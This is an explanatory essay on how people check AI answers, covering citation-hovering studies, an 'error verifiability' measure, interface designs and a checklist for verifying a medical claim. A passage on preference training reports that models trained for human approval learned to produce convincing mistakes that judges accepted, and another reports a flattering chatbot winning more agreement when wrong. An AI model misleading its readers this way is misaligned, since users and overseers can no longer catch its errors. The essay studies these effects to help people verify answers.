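People checked a citation in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had one. A check meant moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address, so people probably read the sources of even fewer answers. But 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once.

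People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people monitor what they distrust. But checking could also have lowered their trust, since someone who hovers over a link about the Moon and finds an address about cookery has good reason to lower her rating. Answers with random citations that people had checked received an average trust rating of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Random citations seem to have stopped reassuring people once they checked them, although the comparison rests on few answers.

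A familiar name can have the same effect as a link. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with twenty people who use AI for news. They scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN and often didn't click on them. Some called trust "a transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited it. Audits show that citations often don't match their sources, so this inference is unreliable.

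### A search engine beside the chatbot

People may ignore a chatbot's links because they prefer to run their own searches. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested this with 199 people, who answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. People could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

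Most participants opened ordinary websites either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63), and only 54 checked some answers but not others. Even the people who checked the most rarely used the chatbot's citations, since links in its answers made up just 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

After the experiment, most participants said they checked when an answer sounded wrong. But they were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, so their suspicions did affect whether they checked, but they weren't much good at telling which answers were wrong.

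Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't predict a more accurate final answer either. One explanation from Yazan and colleagues is that people treated a single page that agreed with the chatbot as enough. The design of the experiment probably matters at least as much. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers by picking the most common misleading answer to each question in the search results. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer is the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. Many pages confirm that mosquitoes kill more people than any other kind of animal, so a hurried reader could easily miss that this answers a slightly different question and take it as support for the chatbot's answer.

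This makes the test hard, and web searches may work better for catching ordinary mistakes. The failure is still realistic, because an AI that searches the web can be misled by the same pages as the person checking it.

People who consulted more AI sources, such as a second chatbot or Google's AI summaries, did get more answers right. Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with other AI tools as an alternative. I'm less sure, because individuals were no more accurate than usual on questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did. People who use several AI tools may just be better at this sort of question.

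Trust helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Knowing more about how chatbots work helped when the chatbot was wrong, although it didn't make people check more often. The sample may be unusual, since most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Error verifiability

People who read a justification may still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a justification helps, called error verifiability.

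A reader first sees a question and an answer and judges whether the answer is right. A reader then judges the same answer with its justification. It can be the same reader or a different one. The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was right. Within each group, the researchers calculate the share of second judgements that are right, then take the plain average of the four shares:

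v = ¼ × (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A score of 1 means that readers with the justification always judged correctly. The equal weights stop a reader from scoring well just by trusting a model that is usually right. If a model gets 90 out of 100 answers right, a reader who accepts them all is right 90% of the time but catches none of the ten mistakes. She gets full marks in both groups of right answers and zero in both groups of wrong ones, so her score is 0.5, the same as for tossing a coin.

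The second example in the table comes from the study itself, where language models judged DeepSeek-V3's solutions to grade-school maths problems:

| Group | Answer | First judgement | Right second judgements, reader who accepts everything | Right second judgements, DeepSeek-V3's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Right | Accepted | 100% | 99.1% |
| v₂ | Right | Rejected | 100% | 95.0% |
| v₃ | Wrong | Rejected | 0% | 26.3% |
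| v₄ | Wrong | Accepted | 0% | 7.3% |
| Average | | | 50% | 56.9% |

DeepSeek-V3 solved 95.9% of the problems, but when it was wrong, its written solutions persuaded nearly every reader. Even among the mistakes that had been rejected at first, readers of the solutions rejected only about a quarter.

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores. Part of this pattern may be unavoidable. A model that gets 96% of answers right leaves few mistakes to measure, and those are likely to be subtle. Some may be errors in the answer key, in which case a reader who accepts the answer is right but gets marked down.

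### Nineteen students and three stand-ins

Most of the readers in the study were language models. To test whether the models could substitute for human readers, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of maths and reading. Each student judged 16 answers to competition maths problems, eight without a justification and eight with one.

The students made 127 correct judgements out of 152 (83.6%) without justifications and 123 out of 152 (80.9%) with them. This difference could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that justifications harmed the students, but it suggests that they weren't much help to people who could work out the problems themselves.

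When the models had to judge without first writing any reasoning, justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. A justification seems to help most when it gives readers something they couldn't have produced themselves. The woman with the two medicines is in that position, but so is anyone who could be fooled by a well-written mistake.

When shown justifications, the models agreed moderately well with the students (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This reasonably supports using models as readers of maths solutions, but the researchers also used them for factual questions without testing any people on those. In the main experiments, the models could reason briefly before the first judgement but not before the second, so some of the errors in the second may be due to the lack of reasoning.

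### Training on approval

After learning from examples of good responses, many models go through preference training, which makes them more likely to write the kind of response judges preferred. Zhu and colleagues tested two small open models before and after this stage. For one of them, Tulu, the share of errors caught dropped most clearly on grade-school maths. Of the wrong answers that had been accepted at first, readers of the justifications caught 71.7% before preference training and 60.2% after it.

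The rest of the data show the same pattern. After preference training, readers caught fewer mistakes in 14 of 16 comparisons (two models, four sets of questions and two groups of wrong answers). They also accepted more of the right answers in 14 of 16, so they generally became more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. The overall score fell on grade-school maths but rose on the other three sets, where the gain on right answers outweighed the loss on wrong ones. A patient might not think that a fair trade, since accepting bad advice could harm her, while rejecting good advice usually just means an extra phone call.

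An innocent explanation for some of this is that training may have removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. Tulu's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 66% to 82% during the same stage.

An earlier experiment makes that explanation less convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to earn approval, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge each output. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, so it can't just have removed the easy mistakes. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but convincing mistakes earned approval, so the training produced more of them.

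This fits with OpenAI's prover–verifier experiment, where people made more mistakes judging solutions from a model trained only to be correct. Training a model for correctness or approval doesn't reward it for making its mistakes easy to find.

### Length, confidence and warmth

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

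They also found a partial remedy. When they changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, so that answers with low confidence sounded unsure, people got better at judging which answers were right. Zhu and colleagues tried a similar method and found almost no improvement. They reworded different numbers of answers to sound unsure, starting with the least confident. Rewording either all or none of the answers usually worked best, and the gains were typically below 0.02.

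The two results can both be right. Cautious wording can convey a model's uncertainty, but it helps only if the model is more uncertain about its wrong answers than its right ones. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested often weren't. The studies also used different readers and questions. Zhu and colleagues had language models give yes-or-no verdicts, while Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely each answer was to be right.

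An AI can also make people trust it less by expressing uncertainty in the first person. In 2024, Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" in AI answers to medical questions. These phrases made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. But as Yazan and colleagues point out, people with the AI still did worse overall and looked things up less than people without it.

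*The Decision to Verify* found that people were more likely to agree with a friendly chatbot than a neutral one when the chatbot was wrong. The friendly version, which half the participants used, opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis, but gave the same information. The effect was only just statistically significant, and accuracy didn't clearly differ between the two groups. When asked how they had decided what to trust, only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

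### When explanations do help

Researchers have mostly found that explanations don't help people catch an AI's mistakes, though for years they expected the opposite. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong is called overreliance. Fok and Weld argue that such explanations fail because they don't make the answer easier to check.

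In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI and varied how hard its answers were to check. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation was easy to follow. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. People also accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes when they were paid more for right answers. They seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

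That helps to explain the students' results too. Reading someone else's solution to a maths problem can take as much work as solving the problem, so a capable student saves little effort by reading it.

The layout of an explanation can make it easier to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning Through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, let people step through a maths solution or view it as a diagram. People found about 86% of errors with the diagram, compared with 74% with ordinary text, and were slightly faster with the diagram. But tidier writing alone may not be enough. When Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite solutions as numbered steps, in formal prose or in simpler language, every version lowered the score on grade-school maths, by 0.015 to 0.080. The readers in that study were models, which don't get tired or lose their place,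 so a better layout would help them less than it would help people.

Two of their methods did work, and both brought in information from outside the original justification:

- For maths, a model compares the solution with several other solutions to the same problem, then rewrites it to point out doubtful steps. This raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083 on all six combinations of model and question set, but it didn't reliably help with factual questions.
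- For factual questions, a model splits the justification into single claims, and a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) judges each one. The rewritten text carries a note beside any claim that looks false or that the stronger model couldn't verify. This raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086.

The second method is closer to a second opinion than to evidence. A reader who sees the note "this date is wrong" has to either trust whoever wrote it or look up the date. But she knows which date to look up, and that may be the most useful thing a checker can give a reader who has only five minutes.

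Debate between models also helped judges in several experiments, partly because a debater can win by pointing out the weak spot in its opponent's argument. In all of these cases, readers got something they could use to test the answer, whereas an ordinary explanation mostly gives them more reasons to believe it.

### Making a check cheaper

Designers can make checking faster by putting the evidence next to the claim. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a user who checks every answer spends 40 minutes per mistake when each check takes two minutes, but under seven minutes when each check takes 20 seconds.

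**Exact passages.** A reader given only a link to a 30-page leaflet has to find the relevant passage. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024), Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues had a system first select short passages from its sources, then write each sentence from them. People needed significantly less time to check the result than with ordinary citations. Because the system wrote from the passages, it was also less likely to have picked them afterwards to fit what it had written. A quotation has to support the whole claim, but leading models often quote too little.

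**Figures linked to their data.** *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to link numbers in generated text to the table cells they come from. Where a figure such as "240 milligrams" belongs, the model writes a reference to a cell, and software fills in the number. Readers can hover over the number to see its cell, which made checking about 20% faster. The model can't mistype the number because the software copies it, but the model can still refer to the wrong cell, such as the one with the adult dose instead of the child's.

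**Inferences marked as inferences.** Suppose a leaflet warns against taking two medicines together, and the assistant adds that leaving twelve hours between them would be safe. A single link after both sentences makes the second look as well supported as the first. The assistant could label the second sentence "my inference, not in the leaflet". The nearest thing to a test of this is a study by Zhu and colleagues, in which notes added to unverified claims slightly helped AI models acting as readers. People might react differently, for instance by treating every unlabelled sentence as proven.

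**Opposing evidence.** In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had people judge factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or Wikipedia passages. People were faster with the explanations and about as accurate overall, but they did worse with them when ChatGPT was wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance but didn't do significantly better than the Wikipedia passages, so a designer who has good passages might as well show those.

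Designers can also force people to stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), for example by making people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people rated the most effective ones lowest, so a company that wants satisfied users has little reason to adopt those designs. Zhu and colleagues add that such measures can reduce reliance on wrong answers without improving reliance on right ones.

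Making answers easier to check doesn't help people who never check them. The 63 participants who opened no ordinary website for any question would probably benefit more from a passage already on the screen than from a better link, because they would see the passage without deciding to look.

### Checking one important claim

Nobody can check every sentence an assistant writes. The following steps take perhaps ten minutes and are meant for a single claim that someone is about to act on, such as a claim that two medicines are safe to take together.

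1. **Write down the exact claim.** Include the details that matter, such as the drug names, the doses and the patient's age. Decide what would settle it, for example a sentence in the current leaflet, before rereading the assistant's reasons.
2. **Open the cited page and find the passage.** Search the page for a distinctive word or number. Check that the passage supports the whole claim, including the dose and the kind of patient, and look at the date. If the passage isn't there, the claim has lost its support, but it may still be true.
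3. **Find a second source without using the assistant's links.** Search for the opposite claim as well, such as "safe to take together". Compare the wording carefully, because a page about a similar drug can seem to confirm the answer in the way that the mosquito pages did.
4. **Redo any calculation.** Take the starting figures from the source and not from the assistant's answer.
5. **Ask again in a new conversation.** Leave out any worry, hope or guess about the answer. If the assistant now gives a different answer, don't rely on either one. If it gives the same answer, that adds only a little, since it may be repeating the same mistake.
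6. **Take any conflict to someone who is responsible for the answer.** A pharmacist can settle the question about the two medicines much faster with both passages in front of her. If a mistake could cause serious harm, ask her even if the sources agree.
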